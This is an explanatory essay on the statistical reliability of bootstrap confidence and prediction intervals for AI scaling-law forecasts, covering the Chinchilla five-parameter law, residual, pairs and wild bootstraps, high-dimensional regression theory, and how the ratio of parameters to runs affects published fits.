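# Are bootstrap intervals on AI scaling-law forecasts reliable when fitted parameters are many and training runs are few?

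## Scaling-law fits and what a bootstrap interval promises

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts an AI model's loss or score from its size, data or compute. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A very large model costs so much that developers can usually train it only once, so they first train a set of smaller models, called a scaling ladder, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. Some also put an error range around the prediction, often using the bootstrap, which refits the curve many times to resampled versions of the same data.

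### The five-parameter law

Much later work borrows its formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the model's size, counted in parameters, and D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which the model's loss approaches as N and D grow without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model could remove. The term A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's finite size, where A sets how large this loss is and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the corresponding term for finite training data.

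(The word "parameter" has two meanings here. N counts the adjustable numbers inside the language model, and there are billions of those. The scaling law itself has five fitted parameters: E, A, B, α and β. From here on, p is the number of fitted parameters in the law, n is the number of independent observations, and p/n is their ratio.)

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law to 240 of the original runs, recovered from a published chart, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give size and data terms of about 0.08 each and a predicted loss of 1.97. The floor, E, makes up more than nine tenths of that loss.

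One observation is one finished training run, recorded as its N, D and final loss. The trillions of tokens used in the run do not raise n. With 240 runs, p/n is 5/240, or about 0.02. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) fits the same five parameters to only 21 points, which makes p/n about 0.24.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) argue in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that the formula lacks theoretical support and often fits markedly worse than the alternatives. They prefer separate curves, each with its own floor, in N with D fixed or in D with N fixed. They report bootstrap 95% intervals for the exponents.

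### How the fit works

Each run's log residual is the logarithm of the loss that the formula predicts minus the logarithm of the observed loss. A log residual of 0.01 means the formula is off by about 1%. Fitting the formula means finding the five parameter values that make these residuals small overall.

The usual measure of whether residuals are "small overall" is the Huber loss, which scores the fit and is separate from the language model's own loss. It squares residuals below a threshold δ but grows only in proportion to them above it, so one failed run cannot dominate the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, which is an error of 0.1 per cent. They found that larger thresholds made the curve follow the low-compute runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs poorly.

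No formula gives the best five values directly, so a numerical optimiser has to search for them. The standard one, L-BFGS, reduces the fitting error step by step from a starting point and can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran it from each of 4,500 starting points on a grid (five values each for α, β and log E, and six each for log A and log B) and kept the best result.

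This recipe is still the standard. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a rival formula, and also tests replacing it with a general-purpose curve-fitting routine and ordinary squared error, as some recent papers do. The switch raised the error on held-out runs by 18% in one test and by 1% in another. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that over half gave little or no information about how they had fitted their curves, which leaves readers unable to check such choices.

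### The bootstrap in three versions

If a laboratory retrained its whole ladder with new random seeds, the losses would differ slightly, and so would the five fitted values and the forecast. A laboratory could measure this variation directly by training many ladders, but that is too expensive. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates the variation from a single ladder by treating its data as if they were the whole population.

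Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, describes the bootstrap in three steps. The first is to draw a new data set of the same size from the original, at random and with replacement. The second is to compute the quantity of interest on the new data set. The third is to repeat both steps many times and use the spread of the results to estimate how much the original result could have varied. For a scaling law, the quantity of interest is usually the predicted loss at some target scale, so each repetition refits the law and computes a new forecast.

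The simplest interval from these repetitions is the percentile interval, which spans the middle 95% of the results. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls it quick and dirty and warns that it is too narrow in small samples. His example is an average of ten observations, which involves only one parameter, so the small sample alone makes the interval too narrow.

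What the method redraws is a choice, and the pairs bootstrap redraws whole runs. A run's size, data and loss travel together, and the new data set contains some runs twice or more and others not at all. Besiroglu and colleagues did this with their 240 runs, drawing 240 with replacement and refitting, 4,000 times over. On average such a draw leaves out about 37% of the runs. For a ladder of 21, that means a typical redrawn data set holds 13 or 14 distinct runs, and the five parameters have to come from those. In return, the pairs bootstrap does not require the formula to have the right shape, as El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, point out. (Hoffmann and colleagues used a relative of it: they sampled 80% of their data 100 times and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles, an interval that Besiroglu and colleagues later disputed.)

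The residual bootstrap keeps each run's model size and amount of data fixed. It fits the curve once, collects the residuals, adds a randomly drawn residual to the fitted curve at each run's position, and refits the curve to these new losses. This makes sense if the formula has the right shape and the scatter around it is equally large at every scale. The second condition looks doubtful for scaling ladders, since Hoffmann and colleagues report larger residuals for their runs below about 10^21 operations than for their higher-compute runs. A residual bootstrap would assign some of the low-compute runs' large errors to higher-compute runs, and some of the higher-compute runs' small errors to low-compute runs.

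The wild bootstrap allows for scatter that differs between runs. It keeps each residual with its own run and multiplies it by a random number with mean zero and variance one, so noisier runs stay noisier in the new data. In the simplest version, used in *CircaFMM* (2026), a statistical framework for finding daily rhythms in gene activity, the multiplier is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Like the residual bootstrap, the wild bootstrap still builds its new data around the fitted curve, so it depends on the shape of the formula.

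### Coverage, and two kinds of interval

The "95%" on an interval describes the method that produced it. Intervals built by that method should contain the true value 95% of the time, and how often they do is called the method's coverage. Horowitz distinguishes the nominal coverage, which is the stated figure, from the true coverage, which can be very different. Statisticians measure the true coverage by simulation. They pick a law, generate thousands of artificial data sets from it, build an interval from each one, and count how many of the intervals contain the value they started with.

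A method's 95% intervals can be too narrow or too wide. If they contain the true value only 80% of the time, anyone who relies on them will be overconfident. Intervals that contain it 99.9% of the time are wider than necessary and may be too vague to help with a decision. One interval from one ladder of training runs is not enough to detect either problem.

It also matters whether the interval is a confidence interval or a prediction interval. A confidence interval is a range for a parameter or for the fitted curve at a given scale, while a prediction interval is a range for the result of one new run, including that run's scatter around the curve. Penn State's course notes, *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, show that the two formulas differ by a single term, the variance of one new observation. More data can shrink a confidence interval towards zero width, at least near the middle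 of the data, but a prediction interval never gets narrower than the scatter of individual runs allows.

A developer about to train one large model needs a prediction interval. But a bootstrap that only refits the curve and records each refitted forecast gives a confidence interval. Getting a prediction interval takes a further step, such as adding a random residual to each forecast. Comparing a real run with a confidence interval makes the forecast look worse than it was.

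### Why error grows with distance

The simplest case is a law in compute alone with a known floor. Subtract the floor from the loss, and call what remains the excess loss. If the excess loss follows a power law, its logarithm falls on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Write x for the base-10 logarithm of compute, x̄ for the average of x over the n runs, and σ² for the variance of the runs' scatter around the line. Ordinary least squares then gives, for the fitted line at a target scale x₀,

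variance of the fitted line at x₀ = σ² × [ 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ]

The 1/n term reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, and the other term reflects uncertainty about its slope. The slope term grows with the square of the distance between the target and the centre of the ladder. An error in the slope changes the forecast little near the centre, where the runs constrain the line, and more with every factor of ten beyond it. The variance for a prediction interval includes one more σ².

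Take nine runs, evenly spaced in x from 10^18 to 10^22 operations, whose excess loss scatters around the line by 2%. Then x̄ is 20 and the sum in the denominator is 15. With so few runs a 95% interval extends about 2.36 standard errors to each side, which gives these ranges for the excess loss:

| Target compute | Powers of ten from the ladder's centre | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
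|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 (centre of the ladder) | 0 | ±1.6% | ±5.0% |
| 10^22 (largest run) | 2 | ±2.9% | ±5.6% |
| 10^24 | 4 | ±5.1% | ±7.0% |
| 10^26 | 6 | ±7.5% | ±8.9% |

Squeezing the same nine runs into a narrower range, from 10^19 to 10^21, widens the confidence interval at 10^24 from ±5.1% to ±9.9%. Training a second run at each of the nine original scales instead narrows it to ±3.3%.

These percentages apply only to the excess loss. In the Chinchilla calculation above, the excess was about 0.16, so a 5% error in it would change the predicted loss of 1.97 by less than 0.01. An interval on total loss can therefore look very tight even when the part that scaling can still reduce is much less certain.

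The formula assumes that the line stays straight all the way to the target. According to Penn State's notes, it applies only when the target lies within the scope of the model, and a run a hundred times larger than any on the ladder is outside that scope. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, draw the same widening band for simulated runs and state that it is conditional on the power law and the floor.

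In practice the floor is unknown. Estimating it adds uncertainty, and errors in the floor are correlated with errors in the amplitude and slope. A power law plus a constant is also curved on logarithmic axes, so a straight line no longer fits. Barkeshli and colleagues find that ignoring the floor and fitting a line anyway can produce an exponent less than half its correct value.

### A forecast as a weighted sum

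When the law is a straight line with height a at x = 0 and slope −α, the forecast at 10^24 operations, where x = 24, is a − 24α. This is a weighted sum of the two fitted parameters, and the weights, 1 and −24, depend only on the target, not on the losses. Any law that is linear in its parameters also gives a forecast that is a weighted sum with weights set by the target, however many parameters the law has.

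Statisticians have proved theorems about weighted sums of the parameters. El Karoui and Purdom ask only whether the bootstrap gives accurate intervals for one such sum, with weights chosen in advance, and they regard this as the least one can require of it. A forecast from a linear law is such a sum, so the theorems apply to it as well as to the individual parameters when their other assumptions hold.

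The five-parameter law is not linear, so the theorems apply to it less directly. Close to the best fit, a small change in the five values shifts the predicted loss by approximately a weighted sum of the changes. The weight on E is 1, the weight on A is 1/N^α, and so on. But these weights depend on the fitted values, and the approximation gets worse as the refitted values move further from the original ones. The theorems are therefore a guide to what to expect for this law, and their conclusions need checking by simulation.

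### The question

Statisticians have shown that the bootstrap goes wrong, even for simple weighted sums, when the number of fitted parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of data points. One position is that this undermines forecasts of the loss and capability of future AI models, and that nobody should trust their intervals. Others can reply that most scaling-law fits have too few parameters per run for the problem to matter. A third possible view is that both sides overlook the largest errors, which come from sources that resampling the existing runs could not reveal, such as a formula with the wrong shape.

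## The case against the intervals: resampling breaks down when parameters are many

The argument against these intervals starts from linear regression, where statisticians can work out exactly how wrong the bootstrap is. The model is

yᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₚxᵢₚ + εᵢ

where yᵢ is the result of observation i, the x's are its p inputs, the β's are unknown coefficients, and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The straight-line scaling law from the previous section is a small case of this model, with p = 2: one input is always 1 and the other is the logarithm of compute.

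Freedman (1981), in *Bootstrapping Regression Models*, proved that the bootstrap correctly approximates the distribution of the least-squares estimates. The classical theory holds the number of parameters p fixed while the number of observations n grows, so p/n shrinks to zero. Later theorems let p grow too, but slowly. Liang and Ma (2026), in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, list typical conditions: p²/n goes to zero for the residual bootstrap, and p^(1+δ)/n goes to zero, for some positive δ, for the pairs bootstrap. Under either condition, p/n still goes to zero.

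El Karoui and Purdom drop that condition. They let p and n grow together so that p/n tends to a constant κ between 0 and 1. Suppose an analyst has 100 observations and 30 coefficients. Classical theory keeps the number of coefficients at 30 as the number of observations grows, whereas El Karoui and Purdom keep it at 30% of the number of observations. Both kinds of growth are hypothetical, since the analyst has only one data set, so the choice between the theories depends on which predicts better. El Karoui and Purdom argue that theirs describes moderate-sized data better, and that its predictions can work surprisingly well even when p is very small.

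### A deliberately easy test

When κ is above zero, the full list of estimated coefficients no longer converges to the truth, because small errors in a growing number of coefficients add up to a total error that never vanishes. Each coefficient still converges at the usual rate, as does any weighted sum whose weights the analyst fixed in advance. El Karoui and Purdom therefore test the bootstrap only on one coefficient or one such sum.

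In 1983, Peter Bickel and David Freedman had already studied the residual bootstrap for least squares with p/n tending to a constant. They showed that there is always some weighted sum of the coefficients for which the bootstrap distribution is wrong. But the weights depend on the data, so an analyst who wants an interval for one particular coefficient could reasonably ignore the result.

(A forecaster has a little more reason to worry about it, since the weights behind a five-parameter forecast do depend on the data. Still, Bickel and Freedman proved only that a bad set of weights exists, and nothing in their theorem says that a forecast uses it.)

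El Karoui and Purdom also simulated well-behaved data, with a correct linear model, independent noise of constant variance, and no outliers. Flaws in the data therefore don't obviously explain a bootstrap failure under these conditions, and real data can only be messier.

### Why residuals understate the noise

The residual bootstrap uses the residuals as a stand-in for the noise. But least squares chooses the coefficients to make the residuals small, so the fit absorbs part of the noise. In the extreme case of a straight line fitted to two points, both residuals are zero, however noisy the points are.

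How much noise disappears depends on each observation's leverage, hᵢ, which measures how strongly the result of observation i pulls the fitted value at its own position. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and it is highest for observations with extreme inputs. The calculation takes four steps:

1. If the noise has variance σ² everywhere, the residual of observation i has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ).
2. The n leverages always add up to p, so the expected sum of the squared residuals is σ²(n − p).
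3. Dividing by n gives an average squared residual of σ²(1 − p/n). The bootstrap draws its artificial noise from these residuals, so that noise has a variance too small by the factor 1 − p/n.
4. With the inputs held fixed, the variance of any least-squares coefficient is proportional to the noise variance. The bootstrap therefore understates the coefficient's variance by the same factor, and its interval is too narrow by the square root of it.

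At p/n = 0.3 the interval is about 16% too narrow. It extends 1.64 standard errors to each side, instead of the 1.96 that a correct 95% interval needs when n is large, so it misses the true value 10% of the time. At p/n = 0.5 it is 29% too narrow, extending only 1.39 standard errors to each side, and misses 17% of the time.

Simulations support this. El Karoui and Purdom generated 1,000 data sets of 500 observations for each setting, with normally distributed inputs and noise, and resampled each data set 1,000 times. Their nominal 95% intervals for one least-squares coefficient missed the true value 9.8% of the time at p/n = 0.3 and 18.8% of the time at 0.5. They reported rates of 10–15% and about 20% at the same two ratios across the fitting methods they tried. Liang and Ma ran the same kind of experiment, also with 500 observations, and got 10.8% and 16.0% for least squares.

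The first three steps hold for any set of inputs, so they apply directly to the nine-run ladder in the previous section, where p/n is 2/9. A residual bootstrap would make the confidence interval about 12% too narrow. The percentile interval also extends only roughly 1.96 standard errors, when it should extend 2.36 with only nine runs. Together, these errors make a nominal 95% interval miss the true value about 13% of the time, even though the law is a perfect straight line.

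The wild bootstrap does no better if it starts from raw residuals. It keeps each shrunken residual at its own position, and the residuals of the smallest and largest runs have shrunk the most. In the nine-run example, the leverage is 0.38 at either end and 0.11 in the middle. The end runs also matter most for a distant forecast because they have the most influence on the slope. At 10^26 operations, the wild bootstrap would understate the variance of the fitted line by about 30%, compared with 22% for the residual bootstrap. Barkeshli and colleagues build the intervals for their three-parameter curves this way, flipping the signs of uncorrected residuals at random. They fit with Huber loss, so the least-squares figures do not apply exactly, but their intervals should also be somewhat too narrow.

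### Why redrawing whole observations overstates the variance

The pairs bootstrap avoids this problem because it does not use residuals. However, each redrawn data set contains only about n(1 − 1/e), or 0.63n, distinct observations. If p/n is above 1 − 1/e, a large redrawn data set will almost certainly have fewer distinct observations than coefficients, so the refit has no unique solution even though the original fit had one.

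Below that limit the refits exist but are too unstable, varying more than the original estimate does. *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) gives a simple explanation. Each refit has the same p but fewer distinct observations, so the effective ratio of parameters to observations rises from κ to κe/(e − 1), or about 1.58κ. A ratio of 0.3 becomes 0.47, and a ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.79. Estimates get noisier as this ratio rises. With standard normal inputs, the variance of a least-squares coefficient is about σ²/(n(1 − κ)), which doubles between κ = 0 and κ = 0.5 and grows without limit as κ approaches 1.

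That is only an intuition, and El Karoui and Purdom give the exact size of the error for least squares with normal inputs. Their Theorem 3.1 treats the bootstrap as a weighted fit, where the weight w of an observation is the number of times it appears in the redrawn data set. For large n these weights behave like independent Poisson variables with mean 1, so an observation appears zero times with probability 0.37, once with probability 0.37, twice with probability 0.18, and so on. In units where the true variance of the coefficient is κ/(1 − κ), the expected bootstrap variance is

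κ / [1 − κ − E(1/(1 + cw)²)] − 1/(1 − κ)

where E is the average over the weights and c is the number that makes E(1/(1 + cw)) equal to 1 − κ.

At κ = 0.5, for example, c comes out at about 2.82 and E(1/(1 + cw)²) at about 0.398. The formula then gives a bootstrap variance of about 2.9, while the true variance is 1. (Strictly, the theorem covers only independent weights that stay above zero. Bootstrap weights break both conditions, and El Karoui and Purdom deal with that separately in their supplement.)

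They summarise the overstatement as a factor of 1.2 to 3 as κ goes from 0.3 to 0.5. The formula gives 1.32 at κ = 0.3, and the median in their simulations was 1.33 at 0.3 and 2.81 at 0.5. The intervals were 15% wider than the correct ones at κ = 0.3 and 74% wider at 0.5. At 0.5, all 1,000 nominal 95% intervals contained the true value.

Intervals so wide that they never miss the true value can hide real differences, for example between the exponents of two training recipes. The bootstrap's failure can therefore make a forecast look either too certain or too uncertain, depending on which version of the bootstrap the author chose.

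The jackknife, a third resampling method, also gives intervals that are too wide. It leaves out one observation at a time, refits, and estimates the variance from how much the refits differ. El Karoui and Purdom prove that with least squares and normal inputs, it overestimates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − κ).

The table shows the three formulas next to the ratios Liang and Ma found in their simulations. Each figure is the estimated variance divided by the true variance, so 1 would be correct.

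| p/n | Residual bootstrap: formula | Simulated | Pairs bootstrap: formula | Simulated | Jackknife: formula | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.75 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

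The formulas describe the limit of large n, but the same pattern appears in small samples. *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap* (2024) repeats the comparison at κ = 0.3 with 20, 50, 100 and 500 observations. At every size, the pairs bootstrap overstates the spread of the estimates and the residual bootstrap understates it.

### Huber loss and absolute errors

Scaling-law researchers usually fit with Huber loss rather than least squares, and the results get worse. El Karoui and Purdom tested Huber loss and L1 loss, which sums the absolute values of the residuals. This table shows how often nominal 95% intervals for one coefficient missed the true value, again with 500 observations and normal noise. The target is 5%, and with 1,000 simulations, chance alone can shift a figure by about 1.4 percentage points.

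| Loss used in the fit | Bootstrap | p/n = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Residual | 4.0% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Least squares | Pairs | 4.0% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Huber | Residual | 5.7% | 6.8% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| Huber | Pairs | 5.4% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| L1 | Residual | 6.3% | 11.3% | 13.7% | 21.0% |
| L1 | Pairs | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

At p/n = 0.1, both bootstraps still look acceptable for least squares but are clearly off for L1 loss. At 0.3, the pairs bootstrap overstates the variance by a third for least squares and roughly doubles it for Huber and L1 loss. The jackknife does worst with L1 loss, where it doubles the variance even at p/n = 0.01 and overstates it about fourteenfold at 0.5.

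For scaling laws the L1 rows may be the better guide, because scaling-law fits can use a much lower Huber threshold. El Karoui and Purdom used a common default of 1.345 times the estimated noise level, which leaves most residuals in the squared part of the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1%. If runs scatter normally around the curve with a standard deviation of 1%, only about 8% of residuals fall below that threshold, and Huber loss treats the rest much as L1 loss would.

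### The repairs and what they need

The residual bootstrap is easy to fix for least squares. Dividing each residual by √(1 − hᵢ) restores the variance that the fit removed, whatever the inputs are, and this corrected the error rates in El Karoui and Purdom's simulations. An approximate version of this correction exists for Huber loss, but it relies on assumptions that fail when p/n is not small, and in the simulations it did no better than using uncorrected residuals.

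El Karoui and Purdom then tried leave-one-out errors as a stand-in for the noise. For each observation, they refitted the model without it and recorded the refitted model's error in predicting it. Ordinary residuals are too small because the model was fitted to the same observations, but leave-one-out errors are too large because they contain the observation's own noise plus the error in the refitted coefficients. For least squares with normal inputs, the leave-one-out errors have variance σ²/(1 − κ) and the residuals have variance σ²(1 − κ).

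One proposal uses a statistical method called deconvolution to remove the added error. It worked when the inputs were normally distributed, but it depends on knowing their distribution. In simulations where some observations were much more extreme than others and the method did not account for this, the miss rate at p/n = 0.5 exceeded 25%.

The other proposal rescales the leave-one-out errors to the right variance, which the analyst estimates from a separate least-squares fit. This reduced the miss rate to between 2.6% and 5.4% for Huber and L1 loss, and to about 7% with the uneven inputs. El Karoui and Purdom think it is the only method that could become a general-purpose bootstrap for this setting. It would also take little extra compute for a scaling law, since refitting the curve once per run takes far less than training the runs. But it assumes the noise is equally large everywhere,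 and the scatter in Hoffmann and colleagues' runs changes with scale.

The pairs bootstrap needs weights that vary less. El Karoui and Purdom replaced the Poisson count w with 1 − α + αw, which pulls every weight towards 1, and solved for the α that gives the right variance. With α at 0.9875 for p/n = 0.1 and 0.92 for p/n = 0.5, the miss rates were between 5.1% and 6.1%. But at p/n = 0.5, setting α to 0.95 instead of 0.92 makes the variance about 30% too large. The right α also depends on the distribution of the inputs, and they present the method only as a proof of principle. Similarly, multiplying the jackknife variance by 1 − p/n works for least squares with normal inputs but helps little when the inputs are uneven.

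Liang and Ma propose learning the distribution of the data instead. They train a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, on the observed inputs and results, then draw new observations from it. With normally distributed inputs, the resulting variance is within about 1% of the correct value at every p/n ratio they tested. With their most uneven inputs, it is 81% too large at p/n = 0.1, compared with 32% for the ordinary pairs bootstrap. They trained on 500 observations, and a ladder of twenty runs would give such a model very little to learn from. Training the diffusion model on residuals alone does not help either, because the residuals are already smaller than the true noise and the model would reproduce them at that size.

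### Later theory, and a counterexample

In *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024) study the same regime for fits with a penalty on large coefficients. They cover ridge regression, which is least squares plus such a penalty, and logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. With almost no penalty and more observations than coefficients, they find the same two errors as El Karoui and Purdom, in the same directions. The best penalty reduces the errors, most of all for the residual bootstrap, but does not remove them. With more coefficients than observations, both bootstraps understate the variance.

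They also show that, as data accumulate, the error relative to the true variance shrinks in proportion to p/n for the residual bootstrap and the jackknife, and in proportion to (p/n)² for the pairs bootstrap. In the first table, going from p/n = 0.2 to 0.1 halves the residual bootstrap's shortfall, from 20% to 10%, but cuts the pairs bootstrap's excess from 12% to 3%. So for least squares with normal inputs, the pairs bootstrap is much safer than the residual bootstrap when p/n is small, but its error becomes very large when p/n is large.

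Some bootstrap procedures remain valid even when p/n is high. Richard (2014), in *Bootstrap tests in linear models with many regressors*, studies tests of restrictions on the coefficients, such as several of them being zero. He proves that bootstrap versions of three standard tests, including the F test, stay valid when p/n tends to a constant, if the noise is independent and identically distributed and the leverages are nearly equal.

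This does not contradict El Karoui and Purdom. The F statistic divides the effect of the restrictions by an estimate of the noise variance, and a bootstrap test repeats that division in every artificial data set. If the artificial noise is too small, the numerator and denominator shrink together and the ratio comes out right. A percentile interval for a coefficient involves no such division, so the missing noise goes straight into its width. An interval built from the ratio of each refitted coefficient's error to its own standard error should benefit from the same cancellation, at least for least squares with equal noise. (More elaborate intervals are not automatically better. El Karoui and Purdom also tried bias-corrected intervals, the type that Barkeshli and colleagues report, and found them erratic at high p/n.)

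### Carrying the result over to a scaling ladder

Nobody appears to have published an application of this theory to scaling laws, so applying it to them is an inference. Researchers still use the standard methods. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), for instance, reports 95% intervals from 1,500 refits of its scaling law, each to a random resample of the runs. How far the theory applies to such intervals depends on three assumptions, all of which are doubtful for a scaling ladder.

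The theorems on the pairs bootstrap and the jackknife treat each observation's inputs as an independent random draw, and the exact versions also assume that the inputs are normally distributed. In practice, a developer chooses the model sizes and amounts of data, often on a regular grid. The residual calculation works for any inputs, so the factor 1 − p/n is the part of the theory that carries over most securely. Correlation between the inputs is harmless in itself, because with normal inputs the pairs bootstrap overstates the variance by the same factor no matter how strongly the inputs are correlated.

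Uneven leverage makes the pairs bootstrap less accurate. Liang and Ma simulated inputs whose overall size varied a lot between observations, so that a few observations had far more influence than the rest. In the most uneven case, the pairs bootstrap overstated the variance by a factor of 1.32 at p/n = 0.1 and about 13 at p/n = 0.5. With normal inputs, the factors were 1.03 and 3.00. A ladder is deliberately uneven, because runs at the extremes provide the most information about the slope. Its pairs intervals could therefore be further off than Theorem 3.1 suggests, though a ladder is a regular grid rather than a random draw with extreme values. Settling the question would require a simulation on the specific ladder.

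The theory assumes a correct linear model, but the five-parameter law is only approximately linear near its best fit and may have the wrong shape. El Karoui and Purdom assume throughout that the model is right, and Clarté and colleagues name a misspecified model as an open question. The theory therefore doesn't cover the combined effect of a wrong formula and a high p/n. It also doesn't cover parameters whose effects are hard to separate using the available runs, which can make a nonlinear fit unstable even when p/n is low.

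One assumption behind the intervals is that noise is independent across runs and equal in size. Training runs in one ladder often share a data set, a code base and a set of tuning choices. If one tuning choice works badly for small models, it shifts all the small runs together, so their errors are not independent. If the scatter changes with scale, the noise is also not equal in size.

Shared errors also raise p/n, because n counts independent observations. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) fits a scaling law to language models that reuse their layers. To account for shared errors, it groups 116 runs by compute budget and architecture into at most 24 blocks and resamples whole blocks instead of single runs. If the runs in a block do share errors, the effective n could be as low as 24, and p/n would be nearly five times its value with n = 116.

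## The first reply: most published fits have few parameters per run

The errors described so far grow with p/n, so one defence of bootstrap intervals is that p/n is usually small in published fits. For the fit to the Chinchilla data, it is only about 0.02, so the classical theory should be nearly right. How widely this defence applies depends on how many other published fits have a similarly small p/n.

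### An inventory of fits

A survey of 51 papers by Li and colleagues allows a rough estimate of parameters per run. They tabulated each law's formula, its number of fitted parameters and, where they could find it, the number of training runs behind it. Of these papers, 45 fit a quantified law, but only 28 describe the curve fitting, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide the scores or model checkpoints needed to repeat the fit. Many do not give the number of data points per law. Those that do report between 4 and several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. With 50 points, a five-parameter law already has a p/n of 0.1.

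The table below covers several laws that are less familiar than the five-parameter one:

- A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, or "experts". Aidan Clark and colleagues fitted such models with a four-parameter law that is linear in its parameters once the loss is on a logarithmic scale, so the theorems on weighted sums apply to it directly.
- Elias Frantar and colleagues fitted a seven-parameter law to sparse models, in which many of the weights are zero.
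- A broken power law, proposed by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, lets the slope change at k points. It has 3 + 3k parameters: three for the basic curve, and a location, a sharpness and a change of slope for each break.
- Sachin Goyal and colleagues' law for mixtures of training data has two parameters plus two more for every mix.
- Hiroaki Mikami and colleagues' law describes how well training on synthetic images transfers to real ones.
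- Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, studied older methods such as random forests and linear regression instead of language models. Each of 127 members of a graduate cohort trained models on seven sizes of training set and fitted a three-parameter power law to the seven errors.

*Fault-tolerant foundation models* fits a separate law at each of 17 rates of simulated hardware faults. Each fit uses 104 runs, with two random seeds for each of 52 combinations of model size and training length.

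The fifth and sixth columns show how a residual bootstrap would affect each fit, whatever method its authors used. A dash means that the row's counts come from Li and colleagues, who record no interval method for that fit.

| Fit | p | n (runs) | p/n | Share of noise variance left, 1 − p/n | Residual-bootstrap interval too narrow by | Interval method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla data, Li and colleagues' survey and the 2024 refit | 5 | 240 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1% | Pairs bootstrap, 4,000 refits |
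| *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, one fault rate | 5 | 104 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2% | Pairs bootstrap, 1,500 refits |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 4 | 56 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4% | – |
| Sparse models, smaller ladder | 7 | 48 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 8% | – |
| Broken power law, one break | 6 | 40 at most | 0.15 or more | 0.85 or less | 8% or more | – |
| Ding, one curve | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 24% | Spread across re-implementations |
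| Barkeshli and colleagues, loss against model size at one data size | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 29% | Wild bootstrap, 4,000 refits |
| Synthetic-to-real transfer | 4 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 35% | – |
| Data mixtures | 4 or more | 5 | 0.80 or more | 0.20 or less | 55% or more | – |

The top rows support the reply. For the Chinchilla data, a 1% error in interval width is too small to matter. The bottom rows don't support it, and they are not unusual. Li and colleagues' tables give both a parameter count and a run count for about 35 papers. More than half of those have a p/n above 0.1, even using each paper's largest ladder, and about a quarter reach 0.3. So the claim that most fits have few parameters per run holds for the famous language-model fits but not for the surveyed literature as a whole, if "few" means at most one parameter per ten runs.

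A high p/n makes an interval less reliable only when a paper reports one, which is less common. Li and colleagues found that most of the papers do not meaningfully validate their laws, and name only a handful that use confidence intervals, measures of fit or bootstrapped values. Fewer of the fits with the worst ratios therefore have published bootstrap intervals than the table might suggest.

They do overlap in Barkeshli and colleagues' curves for small language models. The team trained models of six widths, so a curve of loss against model size at one data size has at most six points. Their wild bootstrap can flip the signs of six residuals in only 2⁶ = 64 ways. The 4,000 refits therefore repeat the same 64 artificial data sets about 60 times each, and a few extreme patterns determine each end of the interval. The team also set their Huber threshold from the spread of the losses themselves.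 When that spread comes mostly from the curve rather than from noise, the threshold is so wide that the fit is close to ordinary least squares, and the 1 − p/n factor should be a fair guide.

### Parameters that the count leaves out

The value of p can understate how much was fitted to the data. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* has a sixth unknown, the floor E, but its largest models were too far from the floor to determine it. The researchers fixed E at 1.55 for every fault rate, the value that best fit their fault-free runs. This keeps p at five, but the intervals then leave out any uncertainty about the floor, even though the size exponent depends on the floor chosen. The researchers also added the law's curvature term after seeing a bend in the residuals of the standard formula, and searching for a better formula uses up some degrees of freedom without adding to p. Deleting awkward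 points has a similar effect, and Li and colleagues list papers that dropped their smallest models, early checkpoints or outliers before fitting.

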